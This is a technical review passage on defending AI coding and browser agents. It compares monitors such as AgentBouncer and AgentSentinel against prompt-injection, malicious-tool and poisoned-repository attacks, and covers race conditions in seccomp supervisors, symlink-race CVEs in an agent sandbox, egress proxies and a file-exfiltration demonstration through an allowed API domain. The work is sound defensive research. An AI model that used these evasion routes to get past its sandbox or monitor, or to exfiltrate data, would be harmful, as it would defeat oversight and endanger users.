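Besides AgentBouncer and an agent with no defence, Joos and Pradel tested five existing approaches. AgentSpec compares each tool call with handwritten rules. The two LlamaGuard variants use Meta's safety classifier, one on the initial prompt and the other on every tool call. Drift has a language model plan the task and then checks whether each call fits the plan. AgentSentinel is Hu and colleagues' system. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded by each route, and its last column shows the percentage of tasks solved without an attack.

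| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Poisoned environment | Poisoned repository | All attacks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 71.5 |
| AgentSpec | 5.9 | 89.4 | 0 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 63.5 |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | 50.6 | 100 | 87.1 | 98.8 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 0 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Drift | 34.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
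| AgentSentinel | 16.5 | 50.6 | 25.9 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 76.5 |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9 | 7.1 | 15.3 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 72.9 |

The malicious-tool column shows attacks that a check on tool calls cannot detect. A call to `validate_patch` is a sensible step in fixing a bug, and it returns an ordinary validation result. Drift and LlamaGuard-Prompt stopped none of these attacks. AgentSpec's rules didn't detect them either, and its figure is below 100% only because it blocked so many harmless calls that the agent sometimes never reached the malicious tool. LlamaGuard-Tool's figure is 12.9% for the same reason. It caused 71.6% of harmless tool calls to fail, and the agent solved one of 85 tasks.

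AgentSpec's perfect score against poisoned environments is also less impressive because one of its rules blocks any command that starts Python. That rule stops the planted scripts, but it also stops most of the agent's own testing.

Small differences in the last column mean little. LlamaGuard-Prompt blocked none of the attack-free tasks, so it did not affect the agent's work, yet the agent solved 75.3% of them with it and 71.5% with no defence. That gap is chance variation, and it is larger than the gap between AgentBouncer and no defence, so AgentBouncer had no measurable effect on the agent's success.

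Its attack figure is harder to generalise. Joos and Pradel chose the attacks, dropping 8 of the collection's 25 categories and turning some minor steps into full attacks. They also had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to the agent they used, and a defence may work less well when a competitor ports it. But AgentSpec's rules came from work on the same attack collection, which probably improved its result. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could rewrite them after seeing how AgentBouncer responded.

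All the results come from one agent, mini-swe-agent, which works mainly through shell commands. The main experiment used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, as both agent and arbiter. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both roles, 7.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent solved 87.1% of the tasks, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's model. Neither result shows how well the approach would work with a much more capable agent that looked for ways around a refusal.

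### When the veto comes too late

AgentSentinel also observes system activity, but three times as many attacks succeeded against it as against AgentBouncer. One reason is that it sometimes acted too late. In the `validate_patch` attack, its auditor correctly judged the deletion to be harmful and killed the process, but the file was already gone. In 24 of the 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the full harm had occurred. It stopped another 37 after part of the harm had occurred. In some of these, a truncated request carrying stolen data had already reached the attacker's server.

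Hu and colleagues describe their system differently, saying that it suspends a process at a sensitive operation and resumes it only after the audit finds the operation safe. Both accounts could be right if the suspension takes effect only after the kernel finishes the current system call. The process could then do nothing further, but a deletion that needs only one call would already be complete. Hu and colleagues' main measure might miss this because it records whether the defence refused the harmful operation, whereas Joos and Pradel checked whether the harm had occurred. Anyone evaluating such a product can run the same test by having it refuse the deletion of a dummy file and then checking whether the file still exists.

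Late reactions account for only 24 of AgentSentinel's 115 failures. Its auditor could not read web addresses or the contents of requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. Killing an unrelated process did not trigger an audit, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

Hu and colleagues report two further gaps, both caused by limits on the auditor's workload. The system enforces its rules only down to a set depth in the process tree, and in two test runs it missed an attack from a process below that depth. It also stops checking a process after spending 110 seconds on audits, so that the tool doesn't time out. A tool that performs enough sensitive operations can therefore use up this time and then run unchecked. A filter that every child process inherits removes the depth limit. When the audit time runs out,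 refusing further sensitive operations is safer, even though the tool may then fail.

Killing a process also does more harm than denying a request when the alarm is false. AgentSentinel wrongly intervened in 2.5% of harmless tool calls, and every one of those calls failed. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one request in 3.4% of harmless calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed as a result, because many programs can keep running after a permission error. Commands that list files, for example, open `/etc/passwd` to look up user names. The arbiter has instructions to protect that file, and such denials made up 79% of the false alarms in the attack runs. The listing command then printed a user number instead of a name.

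### What it costs to check everything

Bug-fixing tasks without an attack required an average of 28,167 decisions each, since even a simple command opens many files. The preset profile settled 96.69% of them, or about 27,200. The two caches settled roughly another 920, leaving an average of 7.8 per task for the language model.

Each decision by the model took about 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. Joos and Pradel replayed the recorded requests and found that without the profile and the caches, the model would have received 28,164 requests per task. Deciding them one after another would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With the profile and caches, the model's decisions took 25 seconds per task and cost less than half a cent.

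The full delay was longer than that, averaging 48 seconds per task (108 seconds with AgentBouncer and 60 without it). The part not due to the arbiter presumably came from intercepting and looking up the other requests. A developer waiting at the keyboard would notice the delay, but it matters less for an agent that works unattended. AgentSentinel consulted its model 63.7 times per task and added about three and a half minutes.

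Almost every decision depends on 60 patterns, so deployers should focus on reviewing them. A person can read all of them in a few minutes, and an overly broad pattern would let requests through without sending them to the model.

### The fixed profile on its own

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without the language model, so that it denied every request outside the profile. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 7 of the 85 tasks (8.2%). The profile did not let the agent save changes to the project, so those seven solutions counted only because the benchmark accepts code changes submitted as text.

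This result is limited evidence about fixed policies in general. Most sandboxes for coding agents, including Claude Code's, let the agent write to the project folder, but Joos and Pradel didn't test a fixed policy with that one extra permission. Adding it might have recovered many of the lost tasks while still protecting system files. They accept that a fixed policy may be enough for work that follows a known pattern. A fixed policy would still have to treat every write to `~/.bashrc` alike.

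*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with a more flexible policy, which allows an operation if the values that steer it, such as the recipient of a message, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. When the system refused all other operations, the agent completed 42.7% of harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. Letting a language model decide those cases instead raised completion to 85.1%, with no measurable increase in successful attacks, which stood at 2.7%. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues had to convert tool calls into events for the monitor. The result supports giving uncertain cases to a model but doesn't test how well the system interprets real file operations.

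Their design also reduces the number of operations that need a decision. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and the monitor checks only what crosses its boundary: changes to the project folder, network requests and the exchange with the user. If a tool deletes `/etc/gshadow` inside the virtual machine, the deployer can throw that machine away. AgentBouncer has to decide whether to allow the deletion because it protects the environment in which the agent works. A disposable machine needs fewer checks where the task allows one, but it doesn't help someone who wants the agent to repair the real machine.

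### What AgentBouncer lets through

The 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer fell into 6 of the 17 categories. Most consisted of requests that were not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

The arbiter often can't tell why a program is reading data. In one attack, a script read a security configuration file, then tried to send it to an outside server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of the four routes but blocked the transfer every time. A deployer who can't judge reads reliably can therefore prevent theft by controlling what leaves the machine. An action that causes harm only after the run, such as saving malicious code that a later build job executes, can look just as innocent as a read.

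Writes are hard to check because the request contains the path but not the content. In 5 of 20 attacks that added malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, the arbiter allowed the write. Joos and Pradel suggest giving the arbiter the content, but a program opens a file before writing to it, so the content isn't available when the first request arrives. The check would have to pause the later write calls as well, or let the program write to a temporary copy and inspect that copy before replacing the original.

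Cached permissions caused 2 of the 36 failures. In one run, a harmless search command needed to read a file about the computer's processors. The arbiter allowed it and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, a directory through which the kernel exposes its settings. When the malicious tool later read a different setting there, the cache allowed it without consulting the arbiter. The instructions already tell the arbiter to extend a permission to a directory only if everything inside is equally safe. A limit in the code, such as a list of directories that no permission may cover as a whole, would be more dependable.

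A cached permission can also become outdated. If a script changes after the arbiter has allowed it to run, the cache still lets it start, although its new file and network requests need separate decisions. AgentBouncer limits this problem by discarding its cache after each run. AgentSentinel can keep some permissions across tasks, and in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an auditor based on GPT-4-Turbo treated operations from an earlier task as safe in the next.

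An attacker can also try to manipulate the arbiter. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from it, but the arbiter still reads the user's task and the agent's explanation, and injected text can influence both. Attacks that placed text in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice the rate of the others. The extra successes came mostly from requests whose harm was not obvious. In one attack, the task described a planted script as a mandatory check, but the arbiter blocked the script when it tried to overwrite cloud credentials.

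Hempel and colleagues tested their system against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model that made the decisions treated the document's instructions as the user's.

The evidence needed for a decision sometimes doesn't exist yet, so Hempel and colleagues let their monitor defer a decision on an operation as well as allow or refuse it. The monitor keeps a doubtful write in a copy that only the agent can see, lets the agent carry on, and decides before the change becomes permanent. If the file is a script that later tries to send out a private key, the monitor can discard the script. Deferral doesn't work for a request whose answer the agent needs immediately, and it can disrupt the steps that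 follow. In a test with open-ended tasks under attack, agents that continued past one held operation kept 90% of their usual success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

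## Keeping a system call unchanged while it is checked

Even if a supervisor judges a paused system call correctly, the kernel can still carry out a different one. While the call is paused, the program can rewrite a path in its memory, or someone can make the same path point to a different file.

### Two reads of one argument

Suppose a test script wants to open a file in the project folder, and a supervisor has to approve the request. On Linux, the supervisor can use seccomp user notification, the feature that passes a system call from a filter to another program. The events then run as follows:

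1. The script makes the system call. The call contains the memory address of the path, not the path itself.
2. The filter refers the call to the supervisor, and the kernel puts the calling thread to sleep before executing anything.
3. The supervisor reads the path from the script's memory and compares it with the policy.
4. The path is in the project folder, so the supervisor replies that the call may continue.
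5. The kernel wakes the thread, reads the path from the same address and opens the file it finds named there.

The kernel pauses only the thread that made the call, and a program can have several threads that share its memory. If another thread replaces the path after the supervisor has read it, the supervisor approves a project file and the kernel opens a different file, such as a private key. The supervisor's log contains the approved path, so nobody reading it would notice the change.

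The type of call and plain numbers, such as a process number or a flag, can't change during the check, because they reach the kernel in processor registers and the kernel copies them before the check begins. But paths, network addresses and the command lines of new programs are stored in memory, where they can still change, and a policy for agents depends mostly on those.

### The warning in the Linux manual

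According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the notification feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions". One reason is the race just described, in which an attacker rewrites the arguments while the call waits. The other is that a program may be able to bypass the supervisor if its existing filters let it install another filter whose result takes precedence over the notification. A deployer can prevent this by blocking the calls that install filters, but programs that install their own filters, such as browsers, may then fail.

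Kernel developers intended the feature for a different job. A container manager can use it to do something that the kernel would refuse to let the program inside the container do, such as mounting a disk. If the manager lets a call continue instead, the kernel's ordinary permission checks still apply. According to the manual, this use is acceptable only if the kernel or another mechanism can block the call when someone changes its arguments to unsafe ones.

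The race affects only calls that the supervisor lets continue, although the warning, taken literally, rules out every security tool built on the feature. When the supervisor refuses a call, the kernel returns an error without executing it. If the supervisor instead performs the call itself, the kernel uses the supervisor's copy of the arguments.

Even reading the arguments requires care, because the supervisor may act on unrelated data. A signal can interrupt the waiting call, and the program can then reuse the memory for something else. The program can also exit, and the kernel can give its process ID to a new process. Each notification therefore has an identifier, and the supervisor has to check with the kernel that it is still valid after opening the program's memory, and again between reading an argument and using it. The supervisor cannot correct an argument in place, because it can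 never safely write to the program's memory.

### Earlier sandboxes with the same flaw

The race is older than seccomp. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes made over several rewrites of Janus, a sandbox with a design similar to today's supervisors. A kernel module suspended each sensitive call while a separate program decided whether to allow it. To prevent argument races, the module copied the arguments into kernel memory as soon as the sandboxed program made the call, and both Janus and the kernel then used that copy. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, because threads share other state besides memory, such as the working directory. One thread can change that directory while another waits for a decision on a relative path.

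Four years later, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson tested how reliably an attacker could win such races against three systems that wrapped extra checks around system calls. Their wrappers ran inside the kernel and intercepted every call, so they appeared to meet Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Watson called this resemblance "deceptively appealing" because the wrapper and the kernel copied the arguments separately, at different times.

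Sixteen of 23 wrappers supplied with one of these systems had at least one such flaw. The sound wrappers included one that used only the system call number and one that relied on the kernel's record of the process's privileges.

Watson's measurements also show that faster checks do not prevent these attacks. Wrappers that ran entirely in the kernel typically left a window of 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, less than 5 microseconds on the test machine. A pre-release version of Sudo, a tool for running commands with another user's rights, consulted a program outside the kernel and left a window of more than 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds. Watson's attacks succeeded every time, and shorter windows did not make them measurably harder. Machines with a single processor were also vulnerable.

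Watson could use Sudo's flaw to make its audit log record a different command from the one that ran. A monitor that only observes an agent can therefore produce a false record if it copies arguments separately from the kernel. The problem also affected systems after 2007. *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs* (Dileo, 2021) described an insecure coding pattern that was common in Linux monitoring tools and recommended a conference talk from the same year on race conditions in those tools.

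Developers had tried to protect the arguments without changing the basic design, but Watson found these repairs unsatisfactory. Marking the memory as read-only during a call can break legitimate programs, since another thread may need to write to data stored next to the argument. The protection also fails if the program can map different memory at the same address. Systrace, one of the three systems, copied arguments to a reserved area, but threads could reach that area too. Giving the wrapper and the kernel one shared copy works better against rewritten arguments, but it requires changes to the kernel's copying code and slows every call that has arguments to copy.

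### Whether AgentBouncer is exposed

AgentBouncer also uses seccomp to pass calls to a process outside the kernel. Whether the race affects it depends on whether AgentBouncer lets an approved call continue or performs it on the program's behalf. Joos and Pradel do not say which it does, only that allowed calls "proceed as usual". They do not discuss argument races, and they had not released the code when they published the paper.

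AgentBouncer's requirement for Linux 5.14 or newer suggests that it may use the second design. That release added a way for a supervisor to hand an open file to a program and answer its call in a single step. A supervisor that only lets calls continue could use version 5.5. But Joos and Pradel don't explain the requirement, and opening files on a program's behalf would cover only some calls. For example, a new program has to start in the process that requested it, so the supervisor can't run it elsewhere and return the result.

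If AgentBouncer does let calls continue, the window lasts about 3.3 seconds, the time its language model takes to return a decision. That is roughly 25,000 times as long as the window in Sudo. Joos and Pradel's tests provide little evidence about this risk, because none of the attacks they describe involves changing an argument during the check.

The rule that forces traffic through AgentBouncer's proxy could have the same weakness. It permits connections only to the proxy and to the machine itself, but the destination address, like a path, is stored in memory and could be changed after the check. A deployer can avoid depending on that check by adding a firewall rule outside the container that blocks every other destination.

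Anyone assessing a similar product should ask its developer which calls continue after approval and what stops their arguments from changing. If the answer is unclear, the deployer should assume that an approved call could become any call that the container's fixed permissions allow.

### When the name leads somewhere else

Copying a path protects its text, but the kernel still has to look up the file, and the same text can lead to a different file by then. Watson distinguishes changes to an argument's value from changes to its meaning, and Garfinkel gives several examples of changes to meaning. Someone can redirect a symbolic link, or move a directory so that a relative path containing `..` leads to a different place. Converting the path to its full form before the check doesn't prevent this, because someone can replace part of the full path with a link afterwards.

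Garfinkel's team tried to solve this by forbidding certain operations. They first considered blocking the creation of links to protected files, but a program could still use links that already existed. Blocking both the creation and the renaming of links was also not enough, because a program could rename the directory that contained one. The team then considered refusing to open links at all, but the option they used applied only to the last part of the path. Garfinkel concluded that restricting calls in this way could not solve the problem in general without making the sandbox fragile.

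The same class of flaw appeared in an agent sandbox in 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, can work with a sandbox called OpenShell, and a file bridge writes files to a local folder before copying them to the sandbox. The official advisory for CVE-2026-44112, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), describes a race in which changing a symbolic link between the check and the write could redirect the write outside the permitted folder. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.21, and version 2026.4.22 fixed it.

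The repaired code checks the resolved destination against the permitted folder, blocks writes through links anywhere on the path, and writes using functions restricted to that folder. A companion advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), covers the same problem in reads. Its fix opens the file first, without following links where the operating system supports this, and then checks that the open file is inside the folder before returning any data.

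OpenClaw had already fixed a related flaw in March. According to GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), the bridge checked the final destination of a write but did not pin the location of the temporary file it created during the write. An attacker who changed the parent directory at the right moment could cause the temporary file to be created outside the sandbox. Developers therefore need to review every operation that uses a path, including the creation of temporary files.

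Public severity ratings for CVE-2026-44112 differ. The GitHub advisory gives it 5.3 or 6.0 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, and rates the attack complexity as high. *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 9.6 and 8.4. Watson's success rate is a reason not to rely on races being hard to win, although those attacks targeted a different mechanism.

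### Filtering on values that cannot change

The simplest fix is to base the decision only on what the kernel has already copied. For example, a seccomp filter can refuse every call that mounts a disk or inspects another program's memory without reading any path. The filter runs inside the kernel, so the call doesn't wait for a supervisor and nothing is read twice.

A plain filter can't distinguish one file from another, so *Sandlock*, an agent sandbox built to avoid the race, uses one mainly for calls that its other kernel rules don't cover.

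The small numbers that programs use to refer to open files and network connections can also change meaning, because a thread can close number 7 and reuse it for something else. The early designers of Janus kept their own record of what each number referred to. Although they were experienced Unix programmers, they overlooked a call that reassigns numbers. Other people looked over the code without noticing, and the mistake was found only during a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel's remedy was to get the current information from the kernel instead of keeping a second record. With several threads, even that information can become outdated before the call runs.

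### Performing the call for the program

A supervisor can copy the path once, check the copy, use that copy to open the file, and return the open file to the program. The original call never continues, so a later change to the program's memory has no effect. The program can then read and write the open file directly, without a check on each operation, unless the policy also controls the content.

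The supervisor still has to deal with links and moving directories. It can follow the same order as OpenClaw's repair, opening the file without side effects and then checking what it opened before handing it over. An option that creates or empties a file would take effect before the check, so the supervisor has to postpone such changes until afterward.

Reproducing another program's call is also difficult. The supervisor may have more rights than the program, or a different working directory. On Linux, `/proc/self` leads to information about whichever process opens it, so a supervisor that opened it for a program would return information about itself. Each supported call needs its own code, and any mistake in that code is a flaw in the security mechanism.

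Sandlock uses this method for network connections. Its supervisor duplicates the program's connection, reads the destination once and sends the request from its own checked copy. This increased the time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra time is negligible compared with a request to a language model, but it could matter to a program that exchanges many small messages.

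Starting a program requires a different method because the call has to continue in the original process. When a policy needs to inspect the command line, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding the arguments, then reads them and lets the call proceed. It also tracks new processes from the moment they start, so that it can freeze them too. If the system's settings prevent this, Sandlock refuses the call, which is safe but means that some programs will not run on such machines.

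Anyone can rename a program, so Sandlock's developers use command lines only as a signal to tighten other rules, not as a boundary. They report ten successful tests of what the sandbox allows and blocks, all covering ordinary file, network and resource limits. None tests whether a program can win a race to change a system call while it is being checked, so the argument for this protection rests on the design.

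### Checking after the kernel has found the file

The check can also run just before the kernel uses the file. By then, the kernel has copied the path, followed the links and found the file. The check receives the kernel's reference to that file, and the kernel then uses the same reference. Changing the path in memory or redirecting a link no longer affects the decision.

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework that places such checks throughout the Linux kernel. Smalley, Fraser and Vance, in *Linux Security Modules*, trace it to March 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented its access controls, SELinux, to kernel developers. Several other projects had their own designs. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in a paper also titled *Linux Security Modules*, wrote that stronger controls were adopted slowly partly because security experts disagreed about which design was right.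 LSM provides common places for checks and lets different modules supply the rules.

LSM predates Watson's attacks by five years. Before those attacks, Garfinkel had identified it as a possible alternative to checks at the system call boundary. Watson later listed it among the designs that avoid separating the check from the use, but added that such frameworks do not remove every race. They let developers prevent races, for example by locking an object so that nothing can change it until the operation is complete.

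The kernel can't hold some of those locks while it waits for a program outside the kernel, and holding the others for the seconds a language model takes to answer would block anything else that needed the object. Checks at this point therefore suit fixed rules, such as "read only these folders", better than judgments about whether a write fits the user's task. Adding custom checks through LSM also generally requires administrator rights.

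Landlock, one of the modules built on LSM, lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and everything it starts. A sandbox opens the permitted folders and attaches the rules to them before the untrusted code begins, so a link created later doesn't extend the permissions. For this reason, Sandlock uses Landlock to enforce its path rules. If a policy restricts only the ports for ordinary TCP connections, Landlock can enforce that too, with no added overhead per call.

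Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel version. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or newer for file rules, TCP port rules and limits on some communication between processes. On an older kernel, it fails to start instead of applying a weaker policy. Landlock does not cover some other network protocols, including UDP, so Sandlock's supervisor handles those.

Some agents already run under kernel checks. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), the open-source runtime Nono has the kernel decide whether to allow an agent's file and network requests, and its users include large enterprises.

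Fixed kernel rules can also limit the damage if a call changes after a supervisor has checked it. If Landlock restricts a process to the project folder, a rewritten path can at worst reach another file in that folder. This meets the manual's condition for letting a call continue, provided the kernel rules block everything unacceptable. The supervisor can then judge the remaining requests by their purpose, and a wrong decision does less harm.

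### Running a separate kernel

A program can also run on its own kernel. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself. It copies an argument from the program's memory and works from that copy, so the host's kernel does not read the program's version again. A virtual machine gives the program a complete guest kernel, and the host controls only the disks, network connections and shared folders it makes available.

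Both options add more overhead than rules in the existing kernel. The table gives the approximate startup times that Sandlock's developers list for each type of sandbox. Their performance tests covered Sandlock and a standard Docker installation, but not gVisor or the lightweight virtual machine Firecracker.

| Sandbox | Approximate startup time | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 milliseconds | The host's |
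| Firecracker | 100 milliseconds | A guest kernel |
| gVisor | 200 milliseconds | A kernel running as a program |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 milliseconds | The host's |

Startup time matters if each short command gets a new sandbox, but much less if one sandbox lasts for a whole task. gVisor can also slow down programs that make many system calls, and it does not exactly reproduce some details of Linux that some build tools depend on. In return, gVisor gives the program less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel. Sandlock relies on that kernel being sound, and its developers recommend a small virtual machine when several mutually hostile users share a computer.

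A separate kernel protects the host, but if a supervisor inside the sandbox reads a path and then lets the guest kernel read it again, a program can still change the path between the two reads. The deployer can avoid this problem by keeping anything valuable out of the virtual machine and checking only what leaves it, as Hempel and colleagues do.

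## Checking traffic as it leaves for the network

Stolen data has to leave the machine, and most actions on outside services start with a network request. A check on outgoing traffic can therefore stop some kinds of harm without analyzing the program that sent the traffic. How well it works depends on how much of each request it can read and whether any traffic can bypass it.

### From an address to a full request

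One IP address can serve thousands of unrelated websites, so a check that receives only addresses and ports may permit far more than the deployer intended.

A domain filter checks hostnames instead. Before sending encrypted traffic, a program requests a connection through the proxy to a named host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy compares the name with a list. If the name is allowed, the proxy relays the encrypted data without reading it, so the filter can't tell whether the program is downloading from the host or uploading to it.

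A decrypting proxy accepts the program's encrypted connection in place of the real server and reads the request, including its method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit it), full web address and body. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs in the sandbox must accept certificates that the proxy issues in the names of other websites.

AgentBouncer uses such a proxy, while AgentSentinel's auditor receives neither web addresses nor bodies. This probably helps explain why AgentSentinel classified the attacker's connection as safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer only twice, in the 100 network attacks that Joos and Pradel ran.

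The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decryption, because the two systems differ in other ways and Joos and Pradel did not test AgentBouncer with decryption turned off. Even without decryption, a list of allowed domains would block a connection to an attacker's server, unless that server was on the list. Decryption matters most when the destination is allowed but the request is harmful.

### Making the proxy unavoidable

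AgentBouncer forces traffic through its proxy with two layers:

1. **The sandbox refuses direct connections.** When a program tries to open a connection, a fixed rule permits it only if the destination is the proxy or the machine itself.
2. **The proxy judges each request.** It treats the method as the operation and the web address as the resource, and adds the body. The request then goes through the same profile, caches and arbiter as a file operation, and the proxy forwards or blocks it.

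The first layer is necessary because programs usually find a proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which they can ignore. OpenAI has described an experimental Windows sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, that tried to block network access by changing these variables and replacing common network tools with stubs. This stops programs that rely on those variables or tools, but not a program that opens its own connection.

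Claude Code's shell sandbox relies on the operating system instead. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no connection to the outside. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the only way out is a local socket leading to a proxy outside the sandbox. On macOS, the operating system blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. The Linux design also avoids the argument race that might affect AgentBouncer's connection rule, because rewriting an address has no effect without a route to it.

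Programs that ignore the proxy settings then fail, even when their destination is allowed. According to Anthropic, this affects most database drivers and plain `ssh`. Its suggested workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox, which removes both the file and network restrictions. A safer option is to run it in a separate container whose firewall permits only the database server.

Joos and Pradel allow connections within the machine because this traffic never leaves the development environment, which is reasonable in a container where every process is supervised. On a developer's own computer, however, a sandboxed program could connect to a debugger or another local service that runs with full access, and use it to act outside the sandbox.

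### How coding agents restrict the network

The table summarises the arrangements described in Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and GitHub's documentation. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on code in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers.

| Product | Default | Rules available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's shell sandbox | Sandbox off; once on, no domains allowed in advance | Host name and port | Web fetch tool, MCP servers and hooks run outside it |
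| Codex on the user's machine | Network off | Host name, through an optional proxy | Turning on the network without the proxy gives unrestricted access |
| Codex cloud | Network on during setup, off while the agent works | Allowed domains, if the user enables access | Setup code has both network access and secrets |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a list of common download sites | Domain or web address, down to a path | MCP servers and setup steps are exempt |

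The settings can be misleading. In Codex, the proxy and network access are separate settings, and turning on one doesn't turn on the other. In Claude Code, the mode that skips permission prompts also lets sandboxed commands reach unlisted hosts, unless a separate setting makes the list strict.

Codex also has a read-only network mode. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode permits only methods that fetch information and disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't tell whether traffic inside an encrypted tunnel is read-only. This helps prevent changes to remote records, but it doesn't prevent data theft, since a request to fetch a page can carry data in its web address.

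Other products allow narrower rules. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* describes OpenShell, a sandbox that can limit which programs may contact a destination and, once the traffic is decrypted, which paths they may request. A rule could allow only the package manager to contact the package registry, although a poisoned package might still misuse the package manager.

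OpenAI (2026) says that in its own use of Codex, it keeps lists of allowed and blocked domains and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also logs the proxy's decisions so that investigators can compare them with the user's request and the agent's tool calls. Copilot reports blocked requests in the pull request, showing reviewers the address and the command that tried to reach it.

Most of the evidence about these restrictions comes from the companies that sell them. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey falls under network egress control, and it concerns messages between agents. The vendors' claims also vary. Anthropic's announcement said that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", but its documentation says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall.

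### Turning web requests back into actions

A browser agent acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click at the same position may open an email on one page and delete it on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent blocked from navigating directly to a site could still reach it by searching for it and clicking on the result.

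One proposal is to check HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask a website to do something. On GitLab, a service for hosting code, a POST request to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account, no matter which clicks produced the request. But whoever writes the check has to know what that address does, and other websites use different addresses for similar actions.

ceLLMate therefore relies on an agent sitemap, a file in which a website's developers list its security-relevant requests and name the action each one performs, such as "PlaceOrder". Developers or other trusted people write policies using these names. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that covers it. The model reads the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, which keeps injected text on those pages from influencing its choice. The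 user confirms the selection, and a browser extension enforces it.

Some policies need information that isn't in the request. To enforce a $50 limit on an Amazon order, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page and keep it up to date, since the page can change before the agent acts. It also has to count orders, or the agent could place two $49 orders.

Meng and colleagues tested how well three models select policies for 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks. Each model chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of the tasks in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a spending limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart and selected permission to add items to the cart. The user would have had to notice this mistake when confirming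 the selection.

ceLLMate's enforcement was tested with 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, for example by deleting projects or creating access tokens. The active policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Every attack required a forbidden action, so the test confirms that the enforcement works but provides little evidence about attacks that use only permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to comment on an issue could still put a secret in the comment.

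ceLLMate added little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with a sitemap of 300.

Creating and maintaining the sitemaps is the harder problem. Meng and colleagues wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations. Every other site would need its own, updated whenever the site's requests changed. ceLLMate adds no protection against actions that a sitemap omits. It also doesn't interpret WebSockets, connections that stay open for live updates, because their messages often use formats specific to one site. Meng and colleagues offer no general fix, but a deployer can block WebSockets on sites that work without them.

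A browser extension can read the page, but another extension might interfere with its decisions. A proxy outside the browser is harder to interfere with, but it can't read the checkout total from the page and may restrict traffic unrelated to the agent.

### When the destination is allowed

A domain filter can allow a request to an approved service even when the request uses the wrong account. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork limited outgoing web traffic to listed domains, which included Anthropic's own API. Injected instructions could make the agent upload the user's files through that API to an attacker's account, where the attacker could retrieve them (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

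PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, then on the more resistant Opus 4.5 in a different scenario. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

A proxy can address this problem by decrypting each request and checking which account it uses. It can replace any credential the program supplies with the deployer's own, or refuse requests that use a different one. Restricting the agent's own login is not enough. OpenAI, for example, ties its employees' use of Codex to the company's workspace, but its published network rules allow every address under `openai.com`. Unless another control stops it, a script could contact those addresses with someone else's key.

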